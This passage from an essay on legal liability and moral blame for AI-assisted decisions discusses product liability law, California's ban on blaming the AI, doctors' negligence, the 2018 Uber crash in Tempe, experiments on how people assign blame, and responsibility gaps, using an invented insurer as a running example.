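- The manufacturer has the ability to supply updates, directly or through someone else.

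The second situation means that a supplier can have control without using it. Suppose a hospital starts using a new tumour-detection system in January 2027. After an update in June, the system misses a tumour, and a doctor signs the report without noticing. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This supplier could not use that defence, because the defect came from an update within its control. The result would be the same if the system had become unsafe because the supplier failed to provide a necessary update.

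The doctor's mistake would not reduce what the supplier owed the patient, because under Article 13 a manufacturer remains fully liable even if someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. The supplier also cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract. The patient could still sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence under national law.

A hospital that only uses the system is not liable under the directive, but it can become a manufacturer by developing software for its own use, as Cigna did with its claims program. It can also become one by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. Unless product safety rules set a different standard, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee and creates or increases a danger.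 Moving a threshold within a range the supplier had planned for would probably not qualify.

The directive would help the invented insurer's patients much less, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A patient who had to pay for a wrongly refused blood test would have no claim under it. If a refusal delayed treatment and the patient got sicker, the patient could try to claim for the injury, but would have to prove that the claims software was defective because it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect.

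Proof may be hard to find. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that firms often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the thresholds or the documents that influenced a result. Under the directive, courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. They must also presume a defect or a causal link if it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant may then try to show otherwise.

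### California's ban on blaming the AI

A company might also try to avoid liability by arguing that the AI system acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

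In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. A bill called AB 316 added this rule to the state's *Civil Code* as *section 1714.46* from January 2026. It covers the supplier, the insurer and probably the doctor.

AB 316 does not make the supplier, firm or approver automatically liable. A patient must still prove the rest of the case, such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. Although the insurer cannot blame the AI system, it can argue that the company that built the system was at fault.

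In California, a jury can divide fault by percentage. Suppose a wrongful denial injures a patient, who is awarded $100,000 for medical bills and $200,000 for pain. The jury finds the supplier 60 per cent at fault and the insurer 40 per cent. The patient can collect the full $100,000 from either company. For the pain, the supplier owes $120,000 and the insurer $80,000. If the supplier were bankrupt, the patient would lose the supplier's $120,000 share.

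The banned defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A firm could say that its AI agent devised a strategy that no one had anticipated. The firm cannot use this to argue that the agent caused the harm by itself, but it can use it as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. Courts could deal with this by asking whether the firm should have foreseen the general type of harm, even if it could not have predicted the agent's exact steps.

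### The doctor who follows or rejects AI advice

A doctor is negligent if their care falls below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor and this harms the patient. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out in 2019 what this rule would mean for doctors who use AI. The table shows the cases in which the patient is harmed.

| AI system's advice | What the doctor does | Likely result in court |
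|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment, which would have been right | Rejects it | Liable |
| Standard treatment, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | Not liable |
| Unusual treatment, which would have been right | Rejects it | Not liable |
| Unusual treatment, which is wrong | Follows it | Liable |

The doctor is legally safest giving the standard treatment, whatever the AI system recommends. This discourages doctors from following bad advice, but also from using the system in the unusual cases where it might detect something they have missed.

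The standard can change, however. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tugs did not carry radios, but a US appeals court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. If AI systems become clearly better than doctors at some task, a court could find a doctor negligent for not using one.

Jurors may judge doctors differently for following AI advice than for rejecting it. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, about 2,000 US adults judged doctors whose patients had been harmed. They judged doctors who had accepted AI advice to give standard care more favorably than those who had rejected it. Doctors who had rejected advice to give unusual care got no similar benefit. The participants read short scenarios rather than sitting through a trial, but the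 result gives doctors some reason to fear that overriding a system will count against them.

Unlike a treating doctor, the insurer's doctor decides about payment and may never meet the patient. *Wickline v State of California* (1986) shows how a court may separate the two roles. Lois Wickline's surgeon asked California's public insurance programme to pay for eight more days in hospital after an operation. The programme approved four. She went home, developed complications and lost a leg. An appeals court overturned a verdict against the programme because her own doctors had decided to discharge her and had not asked for more time. The court said that a doctor who complies without protest remains responsible for the patient.

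The court added that insurers can be liable when defects in the design or operation of their cost-control systems result in harmful medical decisions. This remark did not decide the case, but it suggests that courts should consider the threshold and the caseload as well as the signature.

Patients insured through a US employer face a further obstacle. In *Aetna Health v Davila* (2004), two patients sued under state law for injuries they blamed on refusals to cover care, and the Supreme Court held that federal law on employee benefits overrode their claims. Patients with employer insurance can generally recover little more than the benefit the insurer should have provided. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $350 test may therefore risk little more than paying for it later.

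### Warnings to doctors as a shield for suppliers

In the US, suppliers may have another defence when a doctor uses their product. Under the *learned-intermediary* doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor need not warn the patient. In *Sterling Drug v Cornish* (1966), a federal appeals court described the doctor as a learned intermediary between the company and a patient whose eyesight its drug had damaged. The company lost because it had not adequately warned doctors, who could have watched for early signs of damage.

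The same reasoning could protect an AI supplier that warned doctors its system often misses tumours in dense breast tissue. The defence would apply only to claims about missing warnings, so a patient could still argue that the supplier had designed the system badly.

The doctrine assumes that a doctor can use a warning to make an individual judgement. That is reasonable for a warning to check a certain type of patient, but much less so for a general warning that the system may make mistakes. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to evaluate AI output still followed planted errors. A general disclaimer should therefore do little to protect a supplier from liability. A supplier has a stronger case if it has measured how often the system fails and told doctors where the failures occur.

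### Dividing fault between a firm and its approver

As of December 2026, no published ruling appears to have divided fault between a firm that deployed an AI system and an employee who approved its recommendation. This is partly because of employer liability. If a court finds the invented insurer's doctor negligent, the insurer must usually pay the patient in full, so the patient does not need the court to divide the fault between doctor and insurer.

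An employer may in theory try to recover damages it has paid from the employee responsible. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court at the time allowed this after a lorry driver reversed into his father at work. Employers seldom do this, and California law requires them to cover most losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. Such a claim is more likely to reach court if the approver is an independent contractor with separate insurance.

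The nearest example comes from driving. In August 2025 a Florida jury found a driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash that happened while Tesla's Autopilot was steering and the driver was looking for his dropped phone. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a jury can split fault between a supplier and the person supervising its system. Unlike a driver, who can look at the road, an insurer's doctor may have no access to the file and no say over the time allowed for it.

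### Cheapest prevention or control

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for making the party that can avoid accidents most cheaply pay for them. The judge Learned Hand had already used a similar comparison to define negligence. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a party is careless if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss.

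Suppose each of the invented insurer's 60 wrong denials costs a patient $2,000. Giving the doctor 12 minutes to review each of the 300 recommended denials would take 60 hours and cost $9,000 at $150 an hour. If the doctor then caught 40 errors, the insurer would spend $225 per error caught. The supplier could instead spend $30,000 once to correct a fault in the model, which would prevent 50 errors in every batch, at $60 per error over ten batches. On these figures, the supplier can prevent errors most cheaply, and making it pay for the errors would give it a strong reason to act.

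But the insurer should still pay for the review. After the repair, ten errors remain in each batch, and a doctor who catches two-thirds of them prevents about $13,300 of harm for $9,000. If only the supplier were liable, the insurer would have little reason to spend that money. Hand's test does better because a court can apply it to each company separately. A doctor who has two seconds per file could not spend the 12 minutes, so a court applying the test would usually find the insurer at fault because it set the caseload.

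Assigning liability only by who could prevent the harm most cheaply can also place it on someone who did nothing to create the risk. A patient's physician might be able to correct a wrong denial with an hour's work on an appeal, at a cost of $150, which is less than the $225 the insurer would spend on review. But making the physician pay for the insurer's mistakes would be unfair, and it would leave the insurer no reason to make fewer of them. Courts also rarely have reliable figures for the cost of each precaution.

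Tying liability to control avoids these problems. It is easier to find out who set a threshold than to estimate the cost of every alternative, and it is fair to expect people to answer for what they chose. But companies can arrange to have less control on paper. Under a rule like the one in *Bestfoods*, the insurer's holding company would be safest if its staff never asked about denials. A supplier might leave every setting to its customers and then say it made no decisions, much as Workday does. The US market access rule addresses this by requiring brokers to keep control of their risk checks.

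The EU's definition of a manufacturer's control offers another solution, because it includes the power to update a product even if the manufacturer never uses it. Applied more widely, this idea would make each party liable for the risks it had the power to reduce. In the insurer's case, the supplier would be liable for faults in the model, and the insurer for the threshold and the caseload. Courts could then use Hand's comparison to decide how much each should have spent. This seems fairer than looking only for the cheapest prevention, and it gives companies less reason to ignore risks they could reduce.

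Contracts can undo some of this. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates *indemnities* with its customers, clauses in which one company agrees to cover another's legal losses. If the supplier has more bargaining power, it may get the insurer to cover all claims over the model. Patients could still collect from the supplier, but the supplier would then have little financial reason to spend $30,000 on the repair.

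## Blame, responsibility gaps and shared control

Courts sometimes make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. But blame implies wrongdoing, so it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control. When people share a decision with an AI system, one of them may take the blame for a system they barely controlled, or everyone involved may have had so little control that nobody seems to be to blame.

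### The moral crumple zone and the Uber crash in Tempe

The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term for a person who absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. The public continues to see the technology as sound and the nearest human operator as at fault.

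Elish discusses the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when a test car hit her. Uber had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo, and employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over in an emergency. Television stations repeatedly showed a video of Vasquez looking down just before the crash. The local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

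Elish wrote before the investigation had finished. The fullest evidence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if it could no longer avoid the collision.

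Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, including about five of the last six seconds. But Uber had removed several other safeguards.

| What could have prevented the crash or made it less severe | Who controlled it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | Vasquez | In the last few seconds |
| Software that expected people to cross away from a crossing | Uber | During development |
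| The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off | Uber | Before the trip |
| A second operator in the car | Uber, which had stopped using one | About five months earlier |
| Regular checks of the videos of operators | Uber, whose supervisors said they rarely watched them | Throughout testing |

The NTSB does not assign blame, but it named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls this conclusion surprising because the agency also accepts that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems.

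A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, but Vasquez, the backup driver, was charged with negligent homicide. Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

### What would show that blame was misplaced

One way to test whether an operator deserves blame is to imagine someone else in the same position. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. Vasquez therefore had some control, and there was some basis for blaming her.

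The answer changes if the replacement is an ordinary operator rather than an attentive one. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. If Uber had put 100 ordinary people alone in its cars for months, some would have looked away at the wrong moment. Uber could have expected this and planned for it. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and installed cameras that raised an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds.

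Vasquez deserves some blame for streaming a show for the whole trip. That is worse than letting one's mind wander, and Uber had banned phone use. But the blame was misplaced to the extent that it distracted from Uber's choices, which affected every car in its fleet.

Elish's example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a clearer case of misplaced blame. In 1979 a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. An attentive replacement would have seen the same misleading reading and might well have done the same. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Yet early headlines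 blamed human error, meaning error by the operators.

Blame does not always fall on the person operating the machine. In the 1980s, software faults caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to deliver massive overdoses to patients. The technicians had no way of knowing, and press coverage blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it.

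Elish chose these cases to explain the idea, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed too much. To measure that, researchers would need a representative sample of accidents. One group could rate how much each party knew and was able to do, without learning whom the press or the courts had blamed. The researchers could then check whether operators received more blame than the ratings justified.

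Official rules can also push blame towards the operator. Under US aviation standards, as Elish describes them, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can therefore have failed. An AI supplier could get a similar result with a contract stating that its system only makes recommendations, so that every wrong decision is by definition the approver's.

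### Experiments on whom people blame

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's errors. The researchers kept the accident the same and varied only whether each driver was a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100.

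In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver made the mistake. In the first study, that driver's ratings were about 64 points higher than the other driver's, and it made no reliable difference whether that driver was a human or a machine.

In the other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup driver failed to step in, much as in Tempe. Both drivers had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine.

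| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both drivers erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1: online sample | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2: online sample | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3: the car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4: stories written as news articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5: news articles, nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The direction was the same each time, but the best sample produced the smallest difference, 2.6 points out of 100. That is weak support for the prediction by Awad and colleagues that juries would be too lenient on carmakers. Their first study produced a more striking result. A machine that was the main driver was rated 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup, even though it had done exactly the same thing. Having the last chance to act made little difference, changing ratings by less than seven points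 and not always in the same direction.

People also assume that a human colleague had more freedom than an AI system. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants. The studies described a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants, and didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants gave a human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI system than when it was another person. They did so even when they had to imagine being that human.

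Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous, and in the statistical analysis this explained the effect better than beliefs about whether the AI had a mind. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance. Their results also do not fully fit laboratory evidence that people's sense of their own contribution can follow the quality of the machine quite closely.

Blame also depends on who carries out the harmful act. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a party that was told to make money and decided on its own to hack bank accounts. They blamed that party more than the one that gave the instruction, whether the hacker was a human or an AI.

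### Mock jurors, doctors and firms

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran an experiment on a role closer to the approver's. Mock jurors judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more leniently than doctors who rejected it, although the doctor had the same power to choose in every version.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who was sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in their duty to the patient.

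| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| An AI system missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| An AI system found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |

An AI system that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection from blame, while one that disagreed made the radiologist look much worse. This is partly reasonable, because a doctor who receives a correct warning has a better chance to prevent the harm. But a warning is worth less if most warnings are false. When Bernstein and colleagues also told participants how often the system raised false alarms, the share who faulted the radiologist over the brain bleed fell to about half. A hospital that keeps records of false alarms could therefore help its doctors defend themselves.

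These experiments left out the firm that had installed the system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) included it in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. They asked 199 US adults to judge two accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants could divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three.

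About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system. When they could no longer do so, they often moved some of its share of the blame to the victim or the user rather than giving all of it to the company. This happened in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which they had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues counted.

The range is wide because what counts as shifting blame is debatable. Suppose a juror gives the company 40 per cent, and the user, the victim and the AI system 20 per cent each. If the juror then divides the AI's share among the others in proportion to their own shares, the company has 50 per cent and the user and victim have 25 per cent each. The juror has not changed their mind about the relative fault of these three. But if the victim lost $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's share, the victim receives $75,000 instead of $80,000. If the company answers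 for everything its system does, the victim should still get $80,000.

Other research on how people treat companies is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. They also cite Valerie Hans's finding that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals. On automated cars, they cite an experiment by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Awad and colleagues found the opposite when both drivers erred.

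Together, the experiments suggest that people first look for a visible mistake, which is a reasonable guide to who was in control. If they cannot tell who made the mistake, or if everyone made it, they tend to blame the person more than the machine, and whoever carried out the act more than whoever asked for it. Being last in the chain matters less than the idea of the crumple zone might suggest.

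None of these experiments compared an approver who had enough time with one whose employer had made careful review impossible. Researchers could tell half the participants that the doctor at the invented insurer had two seconds per file, and tell the other half 12 minutes. If participants blamed the doctor equally in both versions, they would be ignoring how much control the doctor had. If they shifted blame to the insurer in the two-second version, the main problem would be that the public seldom learns about an approver's caseload.

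### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers worry about *responsibility gaps*, which are harms for which someone should answer even though nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, in a paper on machines that learn. The maker of an ordinary machine can specify what it will do. If the machine departs from the specification, the maker answers for any harm, and otherwise the operator does. But a machine that keeps learning can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict what it will do.

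In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose the wrong targets, and the commander cannot control which ones it chooses. Sparrow argued that holding either responsible would be unfair, and that punishing a machine that cannot suffer would make no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

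The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning system does, or can foresee it well enough.
3. The system cannot be responsible itself.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for the harm that it does.

The usual reply to step 2 is that people had control earlier. Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon causes harm, since they decide whether to send it. An official at the invented insurer cannot predict which 60 patients the system will wrongly refuse next month, but can prevent all 60 refusals by not using it. The tracing condition relies on the same idea, but also requires that the official understood the system. This reply works less well for someone like the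 insurer's doctor, who joined after the insurer had made these choices.

Another reply, to step 1, is that people can be responsible for risks they knowingly take, even if they do not control how things turn out. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd without aiming is responsible for any death the bullet causes. The insurer's official takes a far smaller risk for a better reason, but also chooses to expose people to harm.

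A firm can know that a risk exists without knowing what will go wrong. Suppose the insurer tests its system on 10,000 claims and finds no errors. By a standard rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the insurer then processes a million similar claims, it should accept that up to about 300 could go wrong, and it cannot say afterwards that nobody could have expected errors.

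The rule holds only if the later claims resemble the ones in the test. If a new disease appears and the system refuses every patient who has it, the test would not have revealed the problem. The insurer may still be at fault for letting the system handle an unfamiliar disease, or for taking months to notice. If the insurer took all reasonable precautions, there might be nobody to blame. Even then, somebody could owe the patients an apology and compensation, since the law already makes parties pay for some harms without proof of fault.

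In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology has created a new kind of gap. He argues that responsibility takes several forms, which people can apply flexibly. These include *answerability*, or having to give reasons for what one did, and *accountability*, or being open to blame or sanctions. At the insurer, managers may be answerable for using the system even if none of them deserves punishment for a particular refusal. Organisations also faced unforeseen harms long before AI. When a carefully tested drug has an unforeseen, rare side effect, people investigate and try to prevent a repeat, and they may conclude that nobody was to blame.

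The best response to Tigard is that an AI system often replaces a person. A patient could blame a claims officer who wrongly refused them for no good reason, but loses that option when software makes the same mistake. An insurer might try to restore it by having a doctor sign every refusal, but a doctor who could not have caught the mistake is a poor substitute for the claims officer, and the signature would only turn a responsibility gap into a moral crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that holding people legally responsible without the relevant kind of control may be both unfair and hard to enforce.

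The argument therefore establishes less than Matthias and Sparrow claimed, because it applies only to harms that nobody could have foreseen with reasonable care. These are probably a small share of what goes wrong in a sign-off. Most of the failures at Cigna, Citigroup and Knight resulted from settings and procedures that identifiable people had chosen.

### The firm as an agent in its own right

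Sometimes many people are slightly at fault and none of them seems responsible for the whole harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but no court convicted anyone for the deaths.

Christian List and Philip Pettit discuss the disaster in *Group Agency* (2011) and argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to understand and judge its options, and have the control it needs to choose between them. An insurer can meet all three conditions, because its board can read reports on wrongful refusals, discuss whether they are acceptable and change the threshold.

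A firm's choice can be more than a summary of its managers' choices, as List and Pettit show with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers at the invented insurer agree to lower the threshold only if the system is accurate on borderline claims and the doctors have time to check the extra refusals.

| | Is the system accurate enough? | Do the doctors have time? | Should the insurer lower the threshold? |
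|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the managers vote on the first two questions and act on the results, the insurer will lower the threshold, although two of the three think it shouldn't. A patient who asks which manager decided this will not get a satisfactory answer. The decision came from the voting procedure, and the firm is responsible for its procedures.

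Some critics reply that a company cannot feel guilt, so blaming it makes little sense. A more practical objection is that blaming the firm lets individuals avoid responsibility. Suppose lowering the threshold produces 160 more refusals and saves the insurer $320,000. If the chance of a $1 million fine is one in ten, the expected cost is only $100,000. The manager who proposed the change may get a bonus, while shareholders pay any fine and may pass the cost on to customers.

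List and Pettit answer that a group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility and does not replace it. People can be responsible for designing a bad procedure, for keeping it after they see the results, and for their own part in carrying it out. In the example, Manager B believed the doctors had no time to check the refusals. B should have said so clearly and asked for the doctors' actual caseloads before the vote.

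Their answer works in principle, but someone still has to examine what individuals did after the firm has paid. A company can often settle a case without saying who chose what. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a named manager to answer for the threshold and another for the caseload, as long as both have the authority to change them. Otherwise, the firm could shift the blame from the person who approves to managers who also lack control.

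### When each party could have stopped the harm

More than one party could have prevented the harm in the Tempe crash. Vasquez could have braked, and Uber could have left the Volvo's emergency braking on, which tests suggest would have avoided the collision or made it less severe. At the invented insurer, the doctor could have refused to sign a wrong denial, the insurer could have kept that type of claim away from the system, and the supplier could have corrected the model.

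In these cases, each party can prevent the harm, but none can cause it alone. Each scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's pivotality measure. "Someone else could have stopped it" is a poor excuse because it is equally true for every party.

This does not mean they all deserve the same blame. Uber had months to think about its safeguards and knew that its software was still in development. Vasquez had seconds to react once Herzberg appeared, though she had chosen much earlier to start watching the show. The number of people a choice could protect also matters, and an insurer's settings affect far more patients than one doctor's signature.

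Adding safeguards can also make each one weaker. If three parties check every claim independently and each catches 90 per cent of errors, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If each party relaxes because the others are checking, and catches only 50 per cent, 125 in 1,000 get through. This can happen without any party being very careless. The deploying firm is usually the only one that can measure all three checks, so it has the main responsibility for noticing when they weaken.

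### When no party could have stopped it alone

A harder case is when each person does their job well and the decision is still bad. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes an analyst who writes a careful assessment, an AI system that summarises it accurately, a manager who turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive who approves the recommendation. An important doubt can disappear along the way without anyone making an obvious error, which Hill calls *qualification attrition*.

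Suppose the invented insurer's supplier reports that its system is accurate for adults but was tested on few claims for children. The summary mentions the limited testing in general terms, the briefing gives only the overall accuracy, and an executive approves the system for all claims. The doctors then sign refusals for children because they have heard the system is reliable. The analyst knew about the limited testing but not how the insurer would use the system. The executive could have excluded children's claims but did not know there was a reason to.

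Hill proposes a theory and does not measure how often this happens, but the theory suggests that the answer depends on the point in time. On the day of a refusal, perhaps no one person had both the knowledge and the power to prevent it. Months earlier, the executive could have required every briefing to list the groups on which the supplier had not tested the system. The insurer as a whole also had all the relevant information, spread across different offices, and it is fair to hold an organisation responsible for failing to bring together what its people know.

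That reasoning fails if no organisation is in charge. One example is the 50 trading firms discussed earlier, whose AI agents could together sell $5 billion of shares in an hour. If sales of more than $4 billion would cause a crash, at least ten firms would have to hold back to prevent it, because each accounts for $100 million. On the pivotality measure, each firm scores only 1/10, because nine others would have to change before its own choice mattered. If 40 firms had to hold back, each would score 1/40, even though together they had caused just as much damage.

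A low score for each firm should not mean that nobody has to act. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be responsible for failing to organise. In one of her examples, passengers on an underground train watch one man attack another. No passenger could stop him alone, but several could together, and they are to blame if they never try. For the trading firms, the equivalent is to warn the exchange or the regulator, which can limit total sales. A firm that knew about the danger and kept quiet deserves some blame, even though its restraint alone would not have prevented the crash.
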